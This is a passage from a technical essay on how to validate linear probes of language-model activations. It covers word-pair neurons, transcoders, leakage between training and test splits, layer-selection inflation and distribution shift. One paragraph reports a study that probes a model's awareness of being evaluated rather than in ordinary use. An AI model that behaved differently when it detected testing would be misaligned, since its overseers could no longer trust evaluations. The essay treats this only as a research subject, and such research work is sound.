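Accessibility depends on the distribution of inputs, so scores of 0.9999 and 0.92 for the same probe can both be right. The matched-token probe has an AUROC of 0.99993 over natural text with all the negatives in their invented proportions, so the phrase is highly accessible on that distribution. But the probe that reads only C has an AUROC of 0.997 on the same text, so a high score on this text is weak evidence that a probe can read the whole phrase.

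Two-token distractors of all three patterns provide better evidence, because a probe can reject all of them only if its answer depends on each token. One-token distractors can show only that no single token is enough. They still help detect probes that ignore word order, if the set includes rearrangements such as "Health World Organization", and help estimate false alarms in natural text.

Apart from sampling error, a probe's score against two-token distractors is a lower limit on how well linear probes can separate the phrase from those distractors. A low score therefore doesn't mean the information is missing. In the matched-token model, all three token signals are present, and noise in the readout lowers the AUROC to 0.92. A linear probe with better weights might reduce that noise.

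Theories of linear accessibility also distinguish typical inputs from difficult ones. The roughly quadratic growth in dimensions that Garg and colleagues proved applies when a linear readout must succeed on every allowed combination of features. Vompa allows a small probability of failure for any given combination, and a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features is then enough. A model can therefore have enough dimensions for a phrase to be readable on most inputs but too few to guarantee this on every near miss. A random sample is suited to checking the weaker requirement. Failures on two-token distractors are direct evidence that the model doesn't meet the stronger one.

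Neither kind of distractor can show on its own that the model represents the phrase as a unit, since a sum of three token signals is enough to pass. Using them together can help. For two tokens, Google DeepMind's team used a measure called non-linear excess, which takes the average activation when both tokens are present, subtracts the averages for each token alone, and adds back the average when neither is present. It is zero for a sum and positive for a signal that appears only when both tokens do. The same idea extends to three tokens. Writing s(·) for the probe's average score on a pattern, the excess is

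s(ABC) − [s(AB_) + s(A_C) + s(_BC)] + [s(A_ _) + s(_B_) + s(_ _C)] − s(_ _ _).

In the matched-token model, the excess is 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. If the activations also contain a signal that adds g points only when the full phrase is present, the excess is g. Any bonus for a pair, such as "World Health", cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The calculation has to use raw scores because a threshold is non-linear. With the shares flagged at the threshold of 2.5, the excess would be about 0.37 even for the plain sum.

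A positive excess would show that the activations contain more than a sum of separate tokens, but it wouldn't show that the model has learned anything about "World Health Organization" in particular. Google DeepMind's team measured how far the outputs of MLP layers depart from such a sum, where 0% is an exact sum and 100% is a complete departure from one. Most trained layers scored 60% to 70%, but layers with shuffled weights still scored 20% to 40%. A researcher could train probes for arbitrary three-token sequences in the same way and check whether the excess for "World Health Organization" is clearly larger.

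## What near-miss negatives leave out: experiments on word pairs

In the matched-token model, text that shares no tokens with the phrase almost never causes a false alarm. If real networks worked this way, a researcher could safely test a probe on near misses alone. Two experiments on word pairs give reason to doubt that they do, at least for probes that read a single neuron.

### Twenty-one word pairs

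In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that detect word pairs such as "social security". A neuron here is one of the values in an MLP block just after its non-linear step. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to a single neuron's value.

The experiments used 21 word pairs whose words mean something quite different together, including "prime factors" and "living room". The pairs came from the thousand most common in part of the Pile, a large collection of text, excluding any in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. For each pair XY, the positives were up to 2,000 passages of 24 tokens ending in XY. The negatives were up to 4,000 passages ending in XZ, with a different second word, and up to 4,000 ending in WY, with a different first word. The probes read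 the last token.

The experiments used seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each pair, many single neurons separated XY from XZ and WY almost perfectly. But across a much wider range of text, these neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

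Adding more near misses would not have revealed this, because every negative for "prime factors" had either "prime" as its first word or "factors" as its second, and "International Coven" has neither. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call it "easy" to tell a pair from its near misses, as opposed to all possible phrases.

In the near-miss scores, all the word-pair neurons had higher recall than precision, which Gurnee and colleagues consider consistent with polysemantic neurons. But the set had four negatives for every positive, and they weighted the two classes equally in training. With these settings, a neuron with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of only 0.95/(0.95 + 4 × 0.05), or 83%, even if it responds to nothing outside the set.

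### How neurons share phrases

Gurnee and colleagues attribute their result to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The largest Pythia model has 524,288 neurons, while Shabalin and Piotrowski counted 30.9 million different word pairs in a billion tokens of web text. If a layer detects more phrases than it has neurons, and each phrase activates at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one phrase.

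Phrases suit this arrangement because only one word pair can end at any given token. The network never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a construction that stores n such phrases in two dimensions. Each phrase gets a point on a circle of radius α, with equal spacing. When phrase i is present, the readout for phrase j is

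max(0, α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b).

If b = −α² cos(2π/n), this is positive for the correct phrase and zero for all the others. The correct readout equals 1 when α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), which is about 1.4 for five phrases and 507 for 100. If two phrases could be present at once, their points would add up and the readouts would be wrong.

The construction describes how a network might store phrases, not how its neurons detect them. But it suggests that superposition should come with large input weights and strongly negative biases, a combination Gurnee and colleagues found mainly in the early layers.

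They also showed how several polysemantic neurons can detect a phrase together. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" but mostly not to its near misses. Each neuron also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

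To see why this can work, suppose three neurons each respond to "social security" and to 1,000 other phrases, chosen independently from a million. Any two would share about one of those other phrases, and the chance that all three shared one would be only about 1 in 1,000. "Social security" would therefore get three contributions, while nearly every other phrase would get at most one.

However, the sum can be high without all three neurons firing, since a phrase that activates one neuron three times as strongly could produce the same total. Even if the sum separates the phrase from other text "almost perfectly", most flags could be wrong when the phrase is rare. The small overlap that causes these errors would be hard to see in a histogram, as with the section titles that activated the paper-title neuron.

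### Are the other phrases really unrelated?

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as polysemantic and language models as using superposition. Others have recently challenged this explanation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because using it everywhere would cause too much interference. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes.

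Inputs that look unrelated may also have something in common. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, its output promotes the word "John", so its role is consistent.

This debate matters for understanding the network, but it has little effect on how to validate a probe. If someone used that neuron to detect references to the Gospel, flagging a mention of a password cracker would be a false positive whether or not superposition caused it. The mistake would not show up in a validation set with only religious negatives.

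### Fifteen hundred word pairs

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the experiment to 1,500 word pairs and compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It uses many more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning.

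Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Its transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer. For Qwen 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of the same size with a Matryoshka objective, which also trains shorter initial portions of the feature list to reproduce the layer's output on their own.

They took the word pairs from a billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. After keeping pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough near misses, they chose the 1,500 with the highest pointwise mutual information,

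log[p(a, b)/(p(a) p(b))],

which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. The values ranged from 5.26 to 14.30. If the logarithm is natural, the words occurred together from about 190 to 1.6 million times as often as chance would predict. For each pair, the dataset had 1,600 positives, 800 negatives without the first word and 800 without the second. None of the negatives were random text.

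A probe can do fairly well on these datasets without detecting the pair. A neuron that responds only to the second word would score the positives above the 800 negatives without that word and the same as the other 800, for an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A useful single-unit probe should therefore score well above 0.75, not just above 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested probes that used either one unit or eight, where a unit is a neuron or a transcoder feature. To see what else the best single unit for each pair responded to, they checked whether the FineWeb passage that activated it most strongly contained the pair. The table gives the range of mean AUROCs over the first six layers and the share of pairs that appeared in their unit's top passage.

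| Model and units | AUROC, one unit | AUROC, eight units | Top example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed neurons | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

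The last model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through 8 of 128 small MLP blocks. The 128 blocks together have 90,112 neurons per layer, which may explain why some neurons are more specialized.

The paper is inconsistent about two details. Its main text gives the neurons' mean AUROC as 0.988, but its layer-by-layer results for single neurons never exceed 0.891 in Gemma 3 or 0.960 in Qwen. The 0.988 is closer to Gemma 3's eight-neuron scores, which average about 0.986, and it equals the best single-feature score for Gemma 3's transcoder. The results section also describes the top-example check as looking at the single strongest example, while the methods section describes it as the share of the ten strongest examples that contain the pair.

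The first inconsistency, an AUROC of 0.988 beside a match rate of 0.0%, matters more. The match rate comes from a check that used one neuron at a time, and Gemma 3's single neurons scored only about halfway between a second-word detector and a perfect one. (Choosing the best layer separately for each pair would raise their average somewhat.) It's less surprising for mediocre detectors like these to have the wrong top examples than for the near-perfect detectors that an AUROC of 0.988 suggests.

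A comparison between two Qwen transcoders avoids this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a plain transcoder with the same number of features but without the Matryoshka objective. The two transcoders had similar AUROCs on the near-miss test, but the top examples for the plain transcoder's selected features contained the pair only 2.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the Matryoshka version.

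The results across models also suggest that near misses don't cover everything important. Qwen's single neurons had a higher AUROC than Gemma 4's routed neurons at five of the six layers, but their match rate was only 0.6%, compared with 20.1% for Gemma 4's. The models differ in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the transcoders.

### How much a top example can tell us

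Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a sparse probe can be accurate even when the feature it uses doesn't represent the concept. The top-example check supports this for some single-unit probes. If a probe gives its unit a positive weight, it flags every activation above its threshold, so a top example without the pair is a false positive with the highest possible score. But we can't tell from one false positive how common the others are.

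Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on all 3,000 occurrences of a pair and an activation of 9 on one line of computer code. It fails the check because its strongest activation is on the code, even though over 99.9% of its activations are correct. A feature that responds most strongly to the right pair would pass, even if it responded almost as strongly to thousands of other phrases and most of its activations were therefore wrong.

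The match rate would be more informative if activations were equally strong on the pair and on other text, because the chance that the strongest example contained the pair would then equal the pair's share of all activations. For Gemma 3's neurons, finding no matches among 1,500 pairs would imply an average share below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. The pair's expected share of the ten strongest examples would also equal its share of all activations, so it wouldn't matter much which version of the check the paper used.

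A unit's strongest activations can differ from its weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Claude did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the full range. The test used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, so neurons in early layers may behave differently.

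A neuron's top examples can also change with the amount and choice of text. In 300 million tokens of the Pile, Gurnee and colleagues found varied phrases that activated the "prime factors" neuron. In a separate set of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might have thought the neuron detected one German word fragment.

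Strong activations may deserve more attention because they seem to have most of the effect on a model's output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But the remaining 7.8% includes far more than the single strongest activation in a collection of text.

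A failed match also doesn't show that the near-miss set left anything out. The top example for a "social security" neuron might be "national security", which is the kind of negative the set already contains. This probably explains some of the failed matches for Gemma 3's single neurons, since they often failed to separate pairs from near misses. Only a top example with neither word of the pair in its place would point to a gap in the validation set, and the match rate counts both kinds of failure together.

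The largest gap in the argument concerns probes that use several neurons. Eight neurons together scored at least 0.982 in Gemma 3, but the top-example check covered only one neuron. As the "social security" example shows, a sum of neurons can isolate a phrase even when each neuron responds to many other phrases. The 0.0% figure is good evidence that individual early neurons in Gemma 3 don't specialize in these word pairs. It is much weaker evidence about accessibility, which depends on whether a linear probe can use the neurons together.

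Still, a high eight-neuron score against near misses doesn't show that the probe would work in ordinary text. If every training negative contains one of the two words, training never penalizes the probe for responding to unrelated phrases. A validation set with the same kinds of negatives won't reveal the problem.

Testing only against random text has the opposite weakness. Tigges and colleagues had a language model use written descriptions of neurons to predict whether each neuron would fire in a passage. The model was 95% accurate when the negative examples were random text. The description "security" could still do well on that test for a neuron that responds specifically to "social security", because few random passages mention security.

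### A count that would settle it

To find out whether near misses cover the important mistakes, a researcher would need to run the probes on ordinary text and count what they flag. AUROC on random text would not be enough, because it can be close to 1 for such rare pairs even when most flags are wrong.

The researcher should therefore fix a threshold before counting, perhaps one that catches 90% of the pair's occurrences in a separate sample. The researcher would then run the probe on 100 million random tokens from FineWeb and use a script to sort its flags into correct detections, near misses of each kind, and text with neither word in its place. The most important result would be the share of false alarms that fall in the last group.

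The rarest of the 1,500 pairs occurred about three times per million tokens, so a sample of this size would contain about 300 occurrences. A recall of 90% would then have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. At that recall, the probe could make no more than 2.7 false alarms per million tokens, or 270 in the whole sample, if at least half of its flags were to be correct. The random error in a count of 270 is only about 16, so the estimate would be precise enough to be useful.

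The existing datasets can't provide this information. Even if a probe made no mistakes on the 1,600 near misses, we could rule out a false-positive rate above about 0.19% on near misses in those proportions, but we couldn't put any limit on its error rate on other text.

Here is what the count might look like for one invented probe:

| Text | Tokens per million | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
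| Target pair | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Near misses | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Neither word in place | 999,597 | 0.001% | 10 |

The probe is 1,000 times as likely to flag a near miss as a token of unrelated text, but unrelated text still causes over 70% of the false alarms. Its precision is 2.7/16.7, or about 16%. Someone who measured only the near misses and correctly adjusted for their natural frequency would estimate a precision of 40%.

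If a real count showed few false alarms in the last group, near misses would be adequate negatives for that probe, provided that the researcher adjusted for their frequency. If most of the false alarms were in that group, even a perfect adjustment would leave out the main source of error. The answer could differ between single neurons, groups of eight neurons and transcoder features, so the researcher should test each.

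For word pairs, the work would take fairly little compute, because one pass through a model's first six layers would provide the activations for all 1,500 pairs. For a property that needs human judgement, people could estimate the probe's precision by labelling only the examples it flagged.

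## When held-out examples are not independent of the training data

A validation set can be a fair sample of the distribution of interest and still give a misleading score. A random split puts each example in either the training set or the validation set, but the same city, person or document can appear in both. Researchers may also have used the validation examples to choose the probe.

### Worse than guessing

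In a 2024 forum discussion, a researcher reported that Llama-2-13B linearly represents XORs of unrelated properties. The XOR of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds, for example when a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but doesn't do both. The data were 1,500 statements like "The city of Lyon is in Peru" and 1,500 negated ones like "The city of Lyon is not in Peru". Probes for the XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

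As a control, the researcher shuffled the model's weights and trained the probes again. Some accuracies then fell below 50%. This puzzled other participants, because a probe that finds nothing useful should be right about half the time.

The researcher trained each probe on a random 80% of the plain statements and a random 80% of the negated ones, and tested it on the rest. That gave 2,400 training examples for a probe with 5,120 weights, so it could easily pick up accidental associations. The participants' explanation was that these associations reverse in the validation set. Suppose 10 statements mention India, five of them true, and eight go into training. If those eight include all five true ones, both statements left for validation are false, and a probe that has learned to associate India with "true" gets both wrong.

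More generally, suppose half of all statements with a given word are true. If the share in the training set is t, the share in the validation set is

v = 0.5 − 4(t − 0.5).

An answer that is overrepresented by 5 percentage points in training is underrepresented by 20 points in validation. In the India example, a probe that gave the more common training answer, and guessed when the answers were tied, would average only 28% accuracy over all possible splits.

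The negations could make this worse. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and if the two splits were independent, 80% of validation statements had their counterpart in the training set. A probe that memorised pairs of city and country but ignored "not" would get all of these wrong, and if it guessed on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 10%. If the label were instead the XOR of "true" and "contains 'not'", which is the same for a statement and its negation, the same memorisation would give an accuracy of 90%. This kind of split can therefore lower or raise a score, depending on whether related examples tend to have opposite labels or the same one.

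One participant suggested drawing both sets at random from the full dataset, with replacement, using perhaps 500 training and 100 validation examples from each group of 1,500. An excess of one kind of statement in the training set would then no longer imply a shortage of it in the validation set. The participant accepted the drawback that some statements would be in both sets. With these numbers, about 28% of the validation statements would also be in the training set, and a probe that memorised them and guessed on the rest would score about 64%. Putting all statements about a country, and their negations, in the same set seems better, although a city paired with two countries could still appear in both sets.

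The researcher also reran the experiment on 10,000 generated texts, mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% would not recur with more data. The new dataset differed in content as well as size, so the rerun can't confirm that the split caused the original low accuracies. The main finding doesn't depend on their cause, since nearly perfect accuracy is also far above a 50% baseline.

### Labels that only repetition can teach

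Repeated words can also make a probe look too good. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, relied on this in their control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label. For parts of speech they drew the labels from the 45 real tags, so every "dog" might count as a preposition. A probe can predict these labels only for words it met in training. The highest possible accuracy is

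c + (1 − c)a,

where c is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training set and a is the chance accuracy on the others. If every test word were new, c would be zero and no probe could beat chance.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They trained these probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

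| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). The probe may therefore be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognize there.

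A selectivity of 4.5 shows that the probe could have memorised most words, but not that it did so when real grammatical patterns were available, so more than 4.5 points of the 97.3% may be genuine. Random labels for words also test only for memorised words, so a probe that relies on prompt format, like the first one Devbunova trained, could still be highly selective. This weakens the case for treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, as Barez and colleagues do.

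*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but argues that this control task is a poor model of a linguistic task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation.

Researchers can adapt the control to whatever repeats in their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.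 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they must distinguish successful states from failed ones at the same position.

### Split by whatever repeats

Examples that share an entity, template, document or conversation should all go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when they don't. They trained detectors to predict whether a language model had answered a question about a scientist correctly. Their data had several questions about each scientist, so a random split put many of the same people on both sides.

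For Llama-3.1-8B, a non-linear probe on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.765 when the people in the test set were absent from the training data, and 0.904 under a random split, where the same people appeared in both. Another detector, which measures how the model reacts when keywords are removed from the question, scored 0.908 on new people and 0.917 under the random split. The random split therefore made the two detectors look almost equally good, although the probe was much worse on new people.

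These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 0.730 instead of 0.765 and says the comparison was not completed for the other two models, although the table includes results for them. The two kinds of split also used different test procedures. But the probe's gain on Llama is between 14 and 18 points in every version of the figures, which is too large to dismiss as an effect of the test procedure.

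A random split, which gives the higher score, suits a detector that will only receive questions about the people in its training data. But someone who claims that the activations indicate whether an answer is correct, whoever the question is about, needs the lower score from testing on people who aren't in the training data.

The repeated unit varies a lot between experiments:

- *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one of eight scenario types at a time, such as all the stories set in a company.
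- *READER* (2026), which identifies the language model behind a response, keeps all 100 responses to a prompt together.
- *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) keeps each author's writing together with the model-generated texts matched to that author.

Sometimes the repetition is hard to see in the text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a probe that had an AUROC near 1 on a control comparison designed to contain no useful signal. Some activation vectors were exact duplicates, and the split had put copies in both the training and test data. Grouping the duplicates so that all copies fell on the same side of the split removed the leak.

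Grouping related examples doesn't always lower a probe's score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected errors in reasoning almost perfectly, and keeping all variants of a problem in the same split changed their AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. This is good evidence that those probes had not memorised the problems, and the check took only one extra run.

If two units repeat across examples, such as people and question templates, a strict test needs examples in which both are new. With five groups of each, fully crossed, each round would use 4% of the data for testing and 64% for training, and leave out 32%. That leaves few examples when the dataset is small, so a researcher might hold out people in one test and templates in another. Neither test would measure how well the probe does when both are new.

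### Choosing among many layers

Grouping doesn't prevent the inflation that comes from choosing a layer on the examples used to report its score. Suppose no layer contains any information about the property, and someone scores a probe at each of L layers on the same balanced set of n examples. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the best accuracy will be about

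0.5 + m √(1 − ρ) × 0.5/√n

on average, where m is the expected maximum of L independent standard normal draws. For 20 layers, m is about 1.87. With 100 examples, the best of 20 useless probes would have an average accuracy of 59% if their errors were independent, and 53% if the correlation were 0.9. With 1,000 examples, these figures fall to 53% and 51%.

Nested cross-validation avoids this inflation. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, uses cross-validation on the rest to choose a layer, trains a probe at that layer, and scores it once on the part set aside. The researcher repeats this for every part and averages the scores. The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Because the chosen layer can differ between rounds, the average may not describe any single layer.

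Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much picking the best layer on the test data inflates accuracy for probes that predict facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They used 16 models, 12 layers of each and 800 examples per task, with no test word in the training set. Accuracy rose by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, which is small compared with the effect of repeated people in Tong and colleagues' data.

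*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports little inflation. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation for one model and 0.026 lower for another. But the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of picking the best number on the test data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of picking the best.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained 480 probes to distinguish tests from ordinary use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. For each dataset, they chose the layer with the best AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. The six selected probes had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 on that same benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues also used it to set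 the classification threshold.

One of the winning probes had an AUROC of 0.816, well above a classifier based on prompt length (0.584) and random directions at the same layer (0.517). The random directions were at a disadvantage because they weren't also given their best layer out of 80. Still, if half of the 400 benchmark prompts were tests and half were not, the best of 80 independent, useless probes would score only about 0.57 by chance, so the search over layers can't explain a score of 0.816.

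For two of the six probes, which were trained on the same benchmark, the validation set may have included the training prompts. The training set had 280 prompts, described as a 70% portion, and 280 is 70% of the 400 prompts in the validation set.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested all six probes on other benchmarks and on real user requests, without changing the threshold. This was a fairer test, because they had not used those data to choose the layers. But they used the results to select one probe for further experiments, so its scores on those data are slightly inflated too.

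### Shuffled labels and plain text

Researchers can measure how well a probing procedure scores on meaningless labels by shuffling the real labels and rerunning the whole procedure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this for probes with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, shuffling the labels 200 times at each layer and comparing the real accuracy with the distribution of accuracies on shuffled labels. Accounting for a search over layers as well would require picking the best layer again after each shuffle.

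When the same people appear in both the training and held-out questions, shuffling labels question by question can't reveal the leak, because two questions about the same person get unrelated labels. Giving each person one random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, keeps the labels consistent across questions about that person and shows how much a probe can gain from the repetition.

Mendi and Bent combined nested layer selection with shuffled labels and a text-only baseline. They probed Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to speak up in a conversation. One set of probes predicted which of five kinds of intervention the conversation called for. Chance was 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.506 before the model began its reasoning and 0.335 at the end, which is 0.135 above chance but only about 0.045 above the shuffled-label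 score.

The text-only baseline was a logistic regression on the words of the prompt, with more weight on rarer words. It predicted the model's decision to speak with an AUROC of 0.631. A probe on the activations before reasoning reached 0.664, but the difference was well within the variation between splits. The activations therefore partly predicted the decision, but there was little evidence that the model had computed anything about it beyond what could be predicted from the words alone.

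The probe's AUROC rose to 0.976 after the reasoning, but by then the model had written an explanation that was not in the text baseline's input. Mendi and Bent acknowledge that a probe at this point may simply recover what the model has just written. A baseline that also received the explanation would be a fairer comparison.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a simple text baseline that used just 10 features of a model's visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the advantage of hidden states depends on the property being predicted. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points to the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the variation between folds. For predicting whether a model would refuse or make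 something up, they added 7.4 points, about four times that variation.

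## Whether scores carry over to shifted data and live traffic

Careful splits and text baselines can show that a probe has learned something about the inputs a researcher collected. Anyone who wants to use the probe later also needs to know how well it will work on different inputs or a newer version of the model.

### Inputs that nobody can sample yet

The arguments for random samples and for similar negatives both concern inputs that researchers can identify and collect. A third view is that the inputs that matter most for safety may lie outside any distribution available today. A model might behave well on all current traffic but badly in a new situation, and a probe validated on current traffic could fail in that same situation.

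In a forum discussion about how far explanations of a model should refer to its data, one interpretability researcher worried much more about explanations that hold only on a narrow distribution than about incomplete explanations that hold everywhere. An early look at how language models do arithmetic used only arithmetic expressions and found interesting patterns, but on the full training distribution the components involved did other things, often as their main function. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem. A simplified version of a model's internal representations can match the full model on the training set and still fail to capture its behaviour on different data.

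The arithmetic example supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. The first explanation failed on the training distribution, which researchers can sample, so a random sample of ordinary text was enough to expose it. Inputs that nobody can sample are a harder problem. Suppose a share ε of future inputs is unlike anything in today's data, and the rest are distributed as they are now. If the probe's error today is R, its future error could be anywhere from

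(1 − ε)R to (1 − ε)R + ε.

If a probe's error rate is 1% on today's distribution and 5% of future inputs are new, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.95%, if it gets all the new inputs right, to 5.95%, if it gets them all wrong. Testing on more examples from today's distribution makes the 1% estimate more precise but hardly narrows this range.

Tests on shifted data can reduce uncertainty about how a probe will perform on live traffic, but only for the shifts they include. A probe's score on a sample of French translations or million-token prompts, for example, estimates its performance on that population. A researcher who reports that a probe "generalises" therefore has to name the shift and give some reason to expect it in use.

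### Truth probes on 18 datasets

The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) reports an early large comparison of probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, now an old model. It trained about 1,500 linear probes to separate true answers from false ones, using eight training methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, and tested every probe on every dataset. The datasets covered varied subjects, including city locations, film review sentiment and school science.

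The main measure was recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average. Its direction was the difference between the mean activations of true and false examples.

An 80% recovery is easier to reach on datasets where the best probe is less accurate. On a two-way choice, guessing recovers about 50% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe is 99.3% accurate, but 71% if it is only 70% accurate. When a commenter on the post raised a similar concern, the author replied that a random probe would do poorly against the best probe for each dataset, which is true only where the best probe is very accurate.

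For most datasets, the author checked whether a probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question, which requires no threshold. For the two datasets without such groups of answers, the author reported accuracy at the best threshold. Someone classifying a stream of single statements would have to choose a threshold in advance, and the comparison provides little evidence about how well that would work.

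Held-out examples from the training dataset would also have been a poor guide to the best method. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for correlations among the activations, beat the plain difference in means on its training dataset but did worse on the others. Another researcher reported the same pattern in the comments.

That researcher also described a more informative shift. In negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", true sentences tend to be less likely than false ones. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B gave it was −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for statements about translations. Truth probes still often worked on these datasets, even though the usual relationship between likelihood and truth was reversed. This is good evidence against the explanation that the probes detect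 likely text.

### From English to French

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose their shifts task by task. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 tasks and tested eight of them on 300 shifted examples each:

- For the phrases "living room", "social security" and "control group", they changed the language of the text.
- For three tasks about historical figures, such as whether a person was a politician, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters.
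- For grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the originals.

One experiment tested whether probes are more robust when trained on sparse autoencoder features than on plain activations. Logistic regression on the activations was generally more robust. Its AUROC in the original language was at least 0.998 on all three phrase tasks, so the ordinary test had almost no room to show which probes would still work in another language.

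The "living room" task shows what went wrong for the autoencoder. Its best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Among the eight features they examined, the one with the second-highest AUROC in English (0.922) had the lowest in French (0.451). A feature whose description mentioned laboratory equipment went from 0.732 to 0.648, about level with the "living room" feature. (With 300 examples, the standard error of these French figures is about 0.03.)

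Features with irrelevant descriptions don't explain most of the drop in AUROC on shifted data. When Kantamneni and colleagues removed the features that a language model ranked as least relevant, AUROC rose by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, much less than the probes had lost. More likely, even the relevant features didn't cover the new inputs.

Whether 0.64 counts as a failure depends on the claim. The validation set needs French text if the researcher claims that the model represents the idea of a living room, but not if the claim is only that it represents the English phrase "living room". The score of 0.99 is evidence for only a small part of the broader claim.

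### Longer prompts for Gemini

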